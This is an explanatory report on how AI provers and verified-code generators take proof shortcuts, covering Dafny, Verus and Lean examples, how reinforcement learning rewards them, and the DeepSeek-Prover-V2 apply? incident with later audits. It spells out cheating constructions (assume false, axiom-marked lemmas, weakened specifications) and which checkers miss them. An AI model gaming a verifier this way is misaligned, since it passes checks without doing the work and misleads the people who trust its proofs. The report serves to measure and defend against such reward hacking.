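# How often AI provers and verified-code generators take proof shortcuts

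## What counts as a proof shortcut, and how is its frequency measured?

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language precise enough for a computer program, called a verifier, to check every step. Mathematicians use verifiers to confirm theorems, and software engineers use them to show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, not just the inputs someone thought to test. In both cases, the verifier checks the proof only against a specification, which is a formal statement of what the theorem claims or what the program must guarantee.

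Writing these proofs by hand is slow, and language models now write many of them. Developers often train the models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and give the reward when the verifier accepts the output. But some accepted outputs don't prove the intended claim. A proof shortcut is any way of getting the verifier's acceptance without proving that claim. Few researchers have published shortcut rates, and they counted different things with different tools, so the terms need defining before the numbers make sense.

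### How Lean, Dafny and Verus accept a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a model states a theorem and then writes tactics, which are short commands that do things like simplify a formula or start an induction. Lean's front end runs the tactics to build a proof term, which spells out the whole argument. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the rules of Lean's logic. The code that implements the tactics can be long and full of bugs, because the kernel should reject any bad term it builds.

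According to the Lean language reference, a proof that Lean accepts follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. The axioms are the weak point because Lean takes them as true without proof, and almost nothing restricts what an author may declare as an axiom. Lean's *Axioms* warns that a false axiom undermines the proofs built on it, and adds that Lean tracks the axioms behind each proof so that people can inspect them.

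Dafny checks programs written in its own language, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. In both, the programmer writes the specification next to the code. Preconditions (`requires`) state what must be true when the code is called, and postconditions (`ensures`) state what must be true when it returns. The verifier turns the program and specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true, and passes them to an SMT solver, which searches for proofs automatically. When the solver can't find a proof, the programmer adds proof annotations, intermediate facts that break the argument into smaller steps.

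Dafny's verification leaves no proof term for a small kernel to recheck. It accepts a program when the solver has proved every obligation from the facts it was allowed to use. The Dafny guide to verification explains which statements the solver must prove and which it takes as known, including every `assume` statement.

### One search method and four ways to cheat on it

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate their training tasks with a linear search in Dafny. Here is a close relative of it, with an honest proof:

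```dafny
method IndexOf(xs: array<int>, key: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= xs.Length
  ensures n < xs.Length ==> xs[n] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> xs[j] != key
{
  n := 0;
  while n < xs.Length && xs[n] != key
    invariant 0 <= n <= xs.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> xs[j] != key
  {
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The method looks for `key` in the array `xs` and returns its position `n`, or the array's length if the key is not found. The three postconditions guarantee that `n` is between 0 and the array's length, that the key is at `n` if `n` is less than the length (`==>` means "implies"), and that the key does not appear before `n`.

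The two `invariant` lines are the proof. A loop invariant must hold before the loop starts and still hold after every pass. At the start `n` is 0, so there are no earlier positions and the claim about them is trivially true. A pass happens only if `xs[n]` differs from the key, so when `n` goes up by one, the claim covers one more position and still holds. When the loop stops, either `n` has reached the end of the array or the key is at `n`. Together with the invariants, this implies all three postconditions.

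**Inserted assumption.** The model adds a fact that the verifier takes as true without proof. It can replace the whole body of the method with this:

```dafny
{
  n := 0;
  assume {:axiom} false;
}
```

Any statement can be proved from a false one, so Dafny accepts the method, which now returns 0 whatever the array contains. The Verus guide's chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* gives a similar example, in which Verus proves that 2 + 2 equals 5 after `assume(false)`. Dafny warns about a bare `assume`, but according to the Dafny reference manual, the `{:axiom}` mark suppresses the warning.

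Assumptions can be much subtler than this. A model could keep the correct loop, drop the second invariant, and assume just before returning that the key occurs nowhere before `n`. The assumption is true and the program is correct, but the model hasn't proved the assumption, so it still counts as a shortcut. A shortcut rate therefore doesn't measure how often programs are wrong.

**Admitted lemma.** A lemma is an auxiliary claim that a larger proof relies on. Here the model states one without proving it, and then uses it:

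```dafny
lemma {:axiom} NothingEarlier(xs: array<int>, key: int, n: int)
  requires n <= xs.Length
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> xs[j] != key
```

The body of `IndexOf` is reduced to `n := xs.Length;` followed by a call to `NothingEarlier(xs, key, n)`. The method now returns "not found" for every array, even one containing only the key. The lemma is false, but it has no body, so the verifier has no proof to check and raises no error. Dafny's compiler would normally flag the missing body, but `{:axiom}` prevents this.

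A model **weakens the specification** when it changes it to require less of the code. If the model deletes the third postcondition, the line `n := xs.Length;` satisfies the other two without any assumption, because the second doesn't cover searches that end in "not found". Adding a precondition can have the same effect. With `requires xs.Length == 0`, the method only has to work on empty arrays, so `n := 0;` is enough. In both cases the proof is valid, but it proves a different claim from the one in the task. This category also includes specifications that the model wrote itself and made too weak.

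**Exploited weak specification.** Now suppose the original task omitted the third postcondition by mistake. The model leaves the other two unchanged and submits `n := xs.Length;`. This submission is character for character the same as the one with the deleted postcondition, so you can tell them apart only by checking the original task.

In the first three cases the model is at fault, because it either did not prove a specification that stated the task properly or was asked to write the specification and left too much out. In the last case the task is at fault, because the model met every written requirement. The same problem occurs in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that asked for an inequality and for the cases in which equality occurs, while the Lean version asked only for the inequality. A prover that solves the Lean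 version has done only part of the original exercise, but the fault is in the Lean statement.

Sometimes the specification and the model are both at fault. Ma and colleagues reproduce an episode in which no program could satisfy the given specification. The model deduced this, then used an unchecked assumption to complete the proof.

The three shortcuts that are the model's doing look different in each language:

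| Shortcut | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted assumption | `assume` | `assume(...)` | a new `axiom` |
| Admitted lemma | a lemma with no body, marked `{:axiom}` | `admit()`, or a lemma marked `external_body` | `sorry` |
| Weakened specification | edited `requires` or `ensures` | edited `requires` or `ensures` | an edited theorem statement, or an edited definition behind it |

Most of these constructs have legitimate uses. For example, `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its code. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* recommends it, with a warning, for connecting a verified program to unverified code. The table has no row for exploited weak specifications because they leave no mark in the submission.

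### Why training can reinforce a shortcut

In training with a verifier reward, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, the verifier checks each one, and each gets a score. Training then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely. Ma and colleagues use a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which gives each attempt an advantage, (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r* is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of the group of attempts at that problem. Every word fragment in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound invariant or to an `assume`.

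In a hypothetical case, a model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot yet solve, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. Seven honest attempts fail. The eighth contains `assume false`, and the verifier accepts it. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the shortcut gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest failure gets about −0.4. If all eight had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. So on problems that are too hard for the model, shortcuts are the only successes it can learn from.

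A shortcut also transfers to new problems better than a real proof, because `assume false` closes any gap in any program, while a loop invariant fits one loop. The model can learn to take shortcuts without any planning. If it samples one by chance, the reward makes another slightly more likely, and that one is rewarded too. This argument assumes that the reward depends only on the verifier's result. Some developers add an integrity audit, a separate check that the specification is unchanged and that the submission neither assumes nor admits anything.

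### Attempt rate and spurious-pass rate

Researchers mostly report two rates. The attempt rate is the share of all submissions that contain a shortcut, whether or not anything catches it. The spurious-pass rate is the share of accepted results that a stricter check later rejects, so it indicates how far a reader can trust a reported score.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 submissions, of which 120 contain a shortcut, so the attempt rate is 12%. The verifier accepts 400 submissions, of which 60 contain a shortcut, so the spurious-pass rate is 15%. It rejects the other 60 submissions with shortcuts for unrelated reasons, such as a syntax error elsewhere in the submission. An integrity audit then removes 50 of the accepted submissions that contain shortcuts. That leaves 10 with shortcuts among 350 accepted submissions, a spurious-pass rate of 2.9%.

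A paper about this model could correctly report a shortcut rate of 12%, 15% or 2.9%. It could also report 6%, because 60 of the 1,000 submissions were spurious passes. The effect on the headline success rate is smaller than a reader might expect from some of these figures. The rate is 40% with the verifier alone, 35% after the audit, and 34% with all spurious passes excluded.

In practice, researchers also wouldn't know that the audit had found only 50 of the 60 shortcuts. With no better tool, they would estimate a spurious-pass rate of 12.5% among proofs accepted before the audit and zero among those that survived it. They would find the last 10 only with a stricter check, perhaps by reading the proofs. Unless the check also wrongly flags honest proofs, a measured spurious-pass rate is a lower bound on the true rate.

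### Why two published rates may not compare

The most obvious difference is the denominator. Besides submissions and accepted results, a study may count problems, and evaluations of provers often allow many attempts at each problem and count it as solved if any attempt passes. Suppose each attempt at an impossible problem has a 1% chance of getting a shortcut accepted (again an invented figure). With 100 independent attempts at each problem, the same behaviour gives a rate of 1% per attempt but about 63% per problem, because a problem counts if at least one shortcut is accepted.

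The measured frequency also depends on whether shortcuts are counted during training or during evaluation on held-out problems, which the model never trained on. A training count covers a model that is still changing, and its outputs are usually sampled with more randomness. Ma and colleagues, for example, sample randomly during training but always take the most likely next token during evaluation. A shortcut that the model produces one time in twenty would appear regularly in the training logs but might never appear in the evaluation.

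The strictness of the check also matters, and Lean offers several levels. In everyday use, a pair of blue check marks in the editor shows that the kernel has accepted a theorem. According to the Lean reference, these marks appear even when the theorem depends on a lemma that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this, because it lists every axiom behind a theorem and Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom named `sorryAx`. A stricter tool, lean4checker, replays the stored proofs through the kernel to catch theorems that bypassed its check. The strictest tool, comparator, builds the submission in a sealed environment, requires its theorem statements to match a trusted copy exactly, and permits only an agreed set of axioms. The reference recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

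A proof can pass at one rung of this ladder and count as a spurious pass at the next. The right verdict on some proofs is also open to dispute. For example, Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer, so anyone relying on the proof must also trust the compiler. The Lean reference describes this as generally trustworthy inside well-behaved tactics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements, and they advise evaluators to forbid the feature or restrict it carefully. Two careful teams could therefore report different shortcut rates for the same set of proofs.

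Finally, a tool may be unable to detect some kinds of shortcut. Searching a submission for banned constructs such as `assume` finds only what is on the list, a limit Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their own audit. A crude search can also flag axioms that the model didn't add, because some benchmark programs already contain axioms written by humans. To avoid blaming the model for those, Ma and colleagues compare each submission with the program it started from. The definition of a shortcut also varies a little. The Verus project's advice on using language models, for example, also lists changes to the executable code as a way of cheating.

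The `dafny audit` command lists every `assume`, every declaration marked `{:axiom}` and every unproved lemma. It returns a success exit code even when it finds some, so an automated pipeline that checks only the exit code would miss them. In a post on proof dependencies, Dafny (2023) describes an optional flag that warns when a proof succeeds without using the statement it was meant to prove, a sign that the assumptions contradict each other. The flag should catch `assume false`, but it would not catch the harmless-looking assumption that the key occurs nowhere before `n`, because that assumption creates no contradiction.

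Exploits of weak specifications are the hardest shortcuts to detect. A comparison with the original task finds no change, and a search for banned constructs finds none. Comparator does not help either, because it does not check whether the statement it receives is correct. For Dafny, *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* presents a more promising approach, which flags code that the specification does not constrain. But it would probably pass the `IndexOf` that always reports "not found", because that method's only line helps prove its two postconditions. The remaining option is for a person to read the specification and judge whether it says what its author meant. Few studies can do that for every task, so a reported rate of zero may simply mean that nobody looked for this kind of shortcut.

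All these rates are based on what a submission contains, so they can't be used to determine intent. The Dafny manual presents `assume` as a normal working tool that lets a programmer assume a fact, finish the rest of the proof, and come back later to prove the fact. A model that runs out of turns halfway through that routine and submits an `assume` is counted the same as a model that has learned to use `assume` to get its submissions accepted.

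## How did invalid proofs enter DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results, and how many were there?

In 2025, a Lean tactic called `apply?` let invalid proofs into the published results of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much like Dafny's `assume`, `apply?` is a tool for working on unfinished proofs. It searches Lean's library for theorems that fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Outside readers identified three invalid proofs. None of them was for the 49 solved problems that the prover became known for, though that total later dropped to 47 for another reason.

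### The claim and the first doubts

DeepSeek announced the prover on 30 April 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (7B and 671B). Both can either write a proof directly or reason in words first. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, reported that the 671B model, reasoning first and with 1,024 attempts per problem, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems translated into Lean. They left out nine of the 658 because those did not work with their version of Lean. They also used miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly easier competition problems in two halves. On the test half, which they kept out of training, the 671B model solved 217 of 244 problems (88.9%). On the validation half, which they used in training, they counted 222 of 244 as solved (91.0%).

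The 7B model did oddly well on PutnamBench when writing proofs directly. It solved 23 problems, including 13 that the 671B model had missed. This ranked second among the four combinations of model size and proof mode tested, although the same combination ranked last on the paper's four other benchmarks. Ren and colleagues attributed the result to a skill the 7B model had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that it often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary whole number, and gave two examples in an appendix.

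The next day Wang Jingting pointed out, in Jiang's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) on the Lean community's Zulip forum, that both printed proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. One is supposed to show that, in an *n* × *n* grid of +1s and −1s with mutually orthogonal rows, any *a* × *b* block of 1s satisfies *ab* ≤ *n*. The proof, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues reprint, rewrites *ab* and *n* with `Cardinal.toNat`, leaves the inequality to `apply?`, and then converts back. It never uses the orthogonality, so `apply?` replaced the whole argument.

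InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, suspected the PutnamBench proofs in general were "nonsense". Nobody outside DeepSeek could test this yet because the company had not released the proofs.

DeepSeek had released its 439 miniF2F proofs. Auguste Poiroux checked them all with Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and at first reported no problems. Pietro Monticone then found an `apply?` in a proof from the validation half. Poiroux's check had missed it because Lean printed no warning about a `sorry`. A text search of the files found no other `apply?`. The one invalid proof represents 0.4% of the 244 validation problems and 0.2% of the 439 released proofs.

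Stricter checks have supported that low figure. Another forum member, GasStationManager, ran the whole set through their own tool, SafeVerify, which replays compiled proofs through the kernel and compares each theorem with a reference copy. Only the `apply?` proof failed, although one valid proof needed a computer with more memory to check. A later audit, *ProofGate*, found no `sorry` in the 438 DeepSeek proofs it examined.

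### Why the checking pipeline accepted them

Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, explained on the forum that its checking script relied on Lean's messages and that the new version should be using the same mechanism. A proof passed if Lean printed no error and no `sorry` warning. In most cases, this check would have rejected a proof that used `apply?`. When Monticone tried to prove `False` with `apply?` alone in Lean 4.9.0, Lean printed the usual warning.

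The invalid proofs contained a second ingredient. In Zhu's thread *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025), the Lean developer Kim Morrison reduced the problem to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean sorts types into levels called universes to prevent paradoxes like the set of all sets. `Type _` doesn't specify the level, and nothing else in this theorem determines it, so Lean should report an error. `Cardinal.toNat` can cause the same problem, because the sizes of sets also belong to a universe level.

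Thomas Zhu traced why Lean showed neither the error nor the usual `sorry` warning. Lean distinguishes a `sorry` that the user wrote from a synthetic one, which Lean inserts after an error. It hides later messages that contain a synthetic `sorry` because the user should already have seen the original error. But `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without first reporting an error. When Lean then reached the universe error, the error message contained that `sorry`, so Lean hid the message. The error still stopped Lean from finishing the theorem, so Lean never reached the later step that prints the ordinary `sorry` warning.

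The output was therefore clean, but Lean had not added `f` to its list of known results, and the kernel had never received a proof of it. Any later line that uses `f` fails. Morrison called this a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, which would let someone actually derive a false statement. In this report's terms, the shortcut is an admitted lemma with the admission hidden.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed which checks would have caught the fault in these proofs. Compiling the file would not have caught it. Neither would lean4checker, which is normally stricter, because the compiled file did not contain the theorem. The simpler `#print axioms` command would have caught it by reporting that the theorem was unknown. So would any tool that looks for the expected theorem in the output, such as SafeVerify or Rob Lewis's autograder for students' Lean homework.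 Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug among the problems that comparator does not address. This seems inconsistent with how comparator works, since it matches theorems against a trusted copy and should detect a missing one.

### Why accounts of the bug disagree

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a single bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0, while forum members found that DeepSeek's exploit worked only up to 4.12. The cutoffs differ because two separate changes to Lean blocked different forms of the exploit. Zhu found that version 4.13.0 had moved the universe check later, so that Lean now added the theorem and printed the `sorry` warning. But `apply?` could still insert its silent `sorry`, and on 3 May Zhu found a different construction, involving a definition marked `partial`, that hid errors even in the newest version. Lean's developers fixed this last known variant in a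 test release of 4.20.0, which is the repair Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite.

A separate fault confused the investigation in its first days. Some forum members had tested the miniF2F proof in the latest Lean instead of 4.9.0, and there `#print axioms` reported that it depended on no axioms. Jason Rute took this as a sign that an AI had found a way round the command meant to expose a `sorry`, then apologised for being too sensationalist. Deming Xu's tests showed that version 4.18.0 listed the hidden axiom correctly but a test release of 4.19.0 did not. DeepSeek had used 4.9.0, so this fault cannot have affected its results. The symptoms also differ, because the later versions of Lean print an error for such a proof.

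### The corrected figures, and which model they belong to

On 3 June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported that all 49 of the 671B model's proofs had passed SafeVerify, so the model's measured rate of `apply?` proofs on PutnamBench is 0 of 49. While reading the proofs, Tsoukalas found that two of the 49 Lean statements contained mistakes that made the problems much easier than the originals. Those two, about 4% of the total, are exploited weak specifications. DeepSeek received the corrected statements, and the count fell to 47.

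| Result | As first reported | After checking | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 671B, reasoning first | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | two faulty statements |
| PutnamBench, 7B, direct | 23 of 658 | at least 2 invalid | `apply?` |
| miniF2F, validation half | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | one `apply?` proof |
| miniF2F, test half | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | none |

The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a competing prover, gives DeepSeek's record as the new total of 47. *Prover Agent* (2025) takes its DeepSeek figures from the revised paper because that version had dealt with the bug.

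The 7B model's results are much less certain. Both printed proofs came from it, so at least 2 of its 23 PutnamBench passes, or about 9%, were spurious. Forum members could not get one of the two proofs to compile as printed, perhaps because the paper had lost some indentation, so the evidence for that one is weaker. But DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025, and according to GasStationManager's summary in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. The true rate could therefore be well above 9%. The first version claimed a combined total of 62 by adding the 7B model's 13 extra problems to the 49, and that total is no longer reliable.

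DeepSeek also removed the `apply?` proof from its miniF2F download and lowered one entry in the results table from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18, which brings the total to the 221 (90.6%) in the table above. It did not settle which model had written the proof. The revised paper still stated that the behaviour did not appear in the 671B model's outputs. GasStationManager doubted this because the results table attributes its results to the 671B model.

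The first version of the paper allows another explanation. Ren and colleagues collected 220 of the 222 validation proofs during training, then got the other two by running the 671B model on the remaining problems. Those two were in a different category from the faulty proof, so the faulty proof was one of the 220. They credit a 90.2% success rate, which is 220 of 244, to a pipeline in which a 7B prover filled in steps planned by DeepSeek's general model. The 7B prover may well have written the invalid step. Because the miniF2F proof dates from training and the PutnamBench proofs come from evaluation, their rates should not be pooled.

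Rute also noticed a disclosure in the revised paper that the prover had exploited contradictory hypotheses in a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite repeating word and its shortest period. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the Lean version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero, which counts as a period of every word in Lean. No word can meet that requirement, so any conclusion can be proved from it.

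### Did the model learn the exploit?

Zhu at first thought that, at least for the universe error, the bug and the model's use of it had coincided by chance. Zhu wrote that cheating on rewards is common in reinforcement learning and that the model needs to write `apply?` only once to learn that it works. Rute asked why, in that case, the model had not used it more, since it could "solve everything with it". Leni Aniva answered that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model long enough for the shortcut to dominate its proofs.

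The mechanism Zhu later worked out suggests a better explanation for why `apply?` turned up in only one of 439 miniF2F proofs. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` could let an invalid proof pass only if the same proof also contained a universe error. Otherwise Lean printed the `sorry` warning and the attempt failed, so a model got no reward unless it produced both together.

It also makes the 7B model's PutnamBench proofs look less accidental. `Cardinal.toNat` has no obvious place in an inequality between two whole numbers, but it supplies what was missing to trigger the fault. After seeing this, Zhu withdrew much of what he had said and wrote that the model seemed to have discovered and exploited the fault. Xin added that he had not seen `apply?` in any proofs from the previous version, even though it ran in the same testing environment, where the loophole was already present.

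DeepSeek's training method could have spread such a shortcut once the model found it. Ren and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization with 32 proofs per problem and rewarded each proof that Lean accepted. If a shortcut passed and the other 31 proofs failed, training would have strongly reinforced the shortcut. The team restricted this stage to problems the model could already solve, which makes such a case less likely. In an earlier stage without this restriction, the prover repeatedly attempted problems it had not yet solved, and every accepted proof went into the data for the next round of training, so an invalid proof that Lean accepted would have become a training example.

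One weakness in this account is that the 671B model also trained on proofs from that earlier stage, yet no one has shown that it learned to do the same. Counting `apply?` in successive training checkpoints would probably settle the matter, but DeepSeek did not take part in the discussion. The proofs in question also have no reasoning to inspect, because the 7B model wrote them in its direct mode. Training probably reinforced the combination in the 7B model, but how strongly is unknown.

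### Training against a checker that may have bugs

In Rute's forum thread, GasStationManager advised developers to put the safest available checker inside the training loop, even if it is slower, because repairing a model afterwards wastes the computing power already used to train it. A few days later, in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) argued that better checkers would not be enough, because a model that explores widely will eventually find any flaw that earns it reward. GasStationManager expected developers to fix that flaw and the next model to find another, with no signal in current pipelines to alert anyone when this happens.

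One proposed remedy was to plant canaries, theorems known to be false, among the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, the checker must be broken. Developers could also include both a statement and its negation and watch for proofs of both. GasStationManager warned that discarding every model that cheats on a canary might leave developers with models that cheat only on other problems. Rute argued that a language model may not even try to prove something blatantly false. The DeepSeek case partly supports Rute's point, because all three invalid proofs were attempts at problems from a respectable source.

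Rute also disputed that bugs are inevitable, arguing that the trusted part of the system can be small and heavily inspected, with independent checkers and perhaps a formally verified kernel. In Rute's view, DeepSeek's mistake was to trust Lean's much larger front end. Rute proposed using a fast checker during training, with regular spot checks by a slower, stricter one, and a rule that the community accepts no benchmark result without the strict check. Such a tool has to compare statements as well as proofs. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives an example in which one added line makes `+` mean multiplication. The file then compiles with a proof that 1 + 0 = 0, and neither lean4checker nor `#print axioms` detects the problem.

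GasStationManager also proposed rewarding a second language model for accurately judging each accepted proof without access to Lean. In a small trial, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both picked out the `apply?` line in the miniF2F proof, but o3 also invented several errors, and both models rejected a valid proof whose final steps they could not follow. When GasStationManager asked them to judge only the statements of the intermediate steps, they approved the outline of the faulty proof as well. That proof relies on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and Zhu had pointed out that the prover wrote the root as a power of 1/*m* in whole-number division. When *m* is 2 or more, that exponent is zero, so the step left to `apply?` is the false statement that any two or more non-negative numbers average at least 1. These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably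 do better, but the trial shows that a reader can approve a step based on its intended meaning and miss an error in how it was written.

Later events support GasStationManager's premise that checkers will keep having bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a fault in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that allowed a bogus proof of the theorem to show up as checked. However, Rute's proposal does not depend on a flawless checker. Strict rechecking of the 49 PutnamBench proofs took about a month and found the `apply?` fault in none of them, and the total fell because a person read the statements.

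## How much do other Lean scores change when proofs and statements are rechecked?

DeepSeek's published scores fell because of both invalid proofs and faulty statements. Accepting an invalid proof can only raise a score, but a faulty statement can raise or lower it, because a bad translation may make a theorem too easy or make it false and therefore unprovable. Researchers have since rechecked other Lean results for both faults.

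### Invalid proofs in a later test of DeepSeek's 7B model

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compared search methods for three small provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B) on miniF2F, PutnamBench and two sets of physics problems. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that Lean accepted and flagged those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that stands in for a missing argument. If a flagged proof also contained a construction known from the DeepSeek incident, they deleted that construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

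All the flagged proofs came from DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Flagged | Solved after audit | Spurious-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

These evaluation results cover 659 problems in Lean 4.15.0, with one run per row. Bodla and Yang count solved problems but do not state how many individual proofs they audited.

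The audit changes which model scores higher. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model solved 44 problems by the original count and 25 after the audit, while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B stayed at 36. When DeepSeek's model wrote whole proofs without search, the audit also reduced the gain from going from 32 attempts to 128, from five extra solved problems to one.

Tree search could in principle steer a model towards shortcuts without training. In this system, the model proposes four possible next steps in English, rates each for usefulness, and writes several complete Lean proofs based on each one. A step's reward is its rating, scaled to between 0 and 1, plus the share of its proofs that Lean accepts. The search then continues from the branch with the highest value of *Q* + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*), where *Q* is the branch's average reward, *n* is its number of visits and *N* is its parent's.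 With 32 attempts per problem, each step gets two proofs, so one accepted shortcut adds 0.5 to the step's reward.

The results don't show this steering clearly. At 32 attempts the spurious-pass rate was higher with search, but at 128 attempts the two methods had almost the same rate. Search mostly found more passes of every kind, including valid proofs. It also ran for only four rounds per problem, so there was little time for a rewarded shortcut to influence later attempts. Bodla and Yang decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure.

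They do attribute the flagged proofs to the `apply?` fault in Lean 4.9.0, but the details don't match that fault well. In that version `#print axioms` would have reported an unknown theorem, but here it found the theorem and listed `sorryAx`. The one flagged proof they print, for a 1997 Putnam problem about towers of powers of two, uses `apply?` but none of the `Cardinal` functions that triggered the original fault. From version 4.13.0, Lean printed its usual `sorry` warning for proofs that had exploited the original fault. Lean therefore probably did warn about these proofs, and the testing software missed the warnings, since Bodla and Yang describe a check that scanned the source text for the word `sorry`. If so, software that read Lean's warnings would have rejected the proofs, and the rates in the table are partly due to a weak check.

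The whole-proof rows need some extra caution. After the audit, DeepSeek's model has 9 and 10 solved problems, and Goedel's has 18 and 22. All four numbers match those in *Prover Agent* for the same models and numbers of attempts, although that paper used Lean 4.9.0 and copied DeepSeek's figures from the company's revised report. Bodla and Yang state that they re-ran every baseline themselves. Four exact matches across different Lean versions would be surprising, especially since Bodla and Yang cite a test in which Goedel-Prover-V2-32B went from 86 solved PutnamBench problems to 75 under a newer version of Lean's mathematics library.

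### Re-running Goedel-Prover-V2-8B

*Prover Agent* describes a system that combines a Lean prover with a general reasoning model. To get a reliable baseline, its developers re-ran Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with stricter checks. They were worried about the `apply?` bug and a separate bug in the REPL, an interactive tool that many testing systems use to send proofs to Lean, so they compiled each proof with `lake build`, Lean's ordinary build command. They also checked that no proof used `apply?`, because compiling alone would miss that bug.

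In the re-run, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 60.8% of the 244 miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 83.3% with 64 attempts, 85.2% with 256 and 85.7% with 512. Subtracting these figures from the scores its developers published doesn't give a spurious-pass rate. A re-run produces new proofs, so chance, small differences in set-up and the stricter check all affect the result.

The version of Lean can change scores more than rechecking proofs or statements does. In the test that Bodla and Yang cite, the newer library also lowered Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's miniF2F score from 90% to 80%, with no change to the model. Someone who re-ran an old prover on a current version of Lean could easily mistake such a drop for the removal of invalid proofs. Rechecking the original proofs, as the PutnamBench maintainer did with DeepSeek's 49, is more informative.

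Bodla and Yang checked individual proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and found no dependence on `sorryAx` on any of the four benchmarks. They found none in Kimina's proofs either. The stricter build therefore probably had few invalid proofs of this kind to remove. But neither paper audited the 32B Goedel model, so this result does not cover its 86 PutnamBench solutions.

### What the 4,833 benchmark findings mean

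Checking for `sorryAx` cannot reveal a faulty statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements by running automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in total, counting every copy separately. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong.

Most of the other findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. For each division, a checker tries to prove from the problem's hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and warns if it can't. Some of these warnings are harmless because the hypotheses do rule out zero, but the checker can't prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark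 by hand and judged 42 (76%) to be real problems.

| Benchmark version | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath, Lite subset | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |
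| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing 398 by 10,318 would not give a meaningful error rate, because the table includes miniF2F seven times and counts both the full FormalMath set and its Lite subset. One statement can also trigger several findings. The certified column is more useful for a single version. At most 141 of FormalMath's 5,560 problems, or 2.5%, have a certified defect.

ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its prover, accounts for more than half of the certified total. In 199 cases the problem files declare an `axiom`, so a prover could cite the declared fact without proving it. This is a serious loophole, but it doesn't mean the mathematics is wrong. One such axiom quoted in the paper states that −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1 whenever *a* > −1, which is true. The other certified findings across all 13 versions also total 199.

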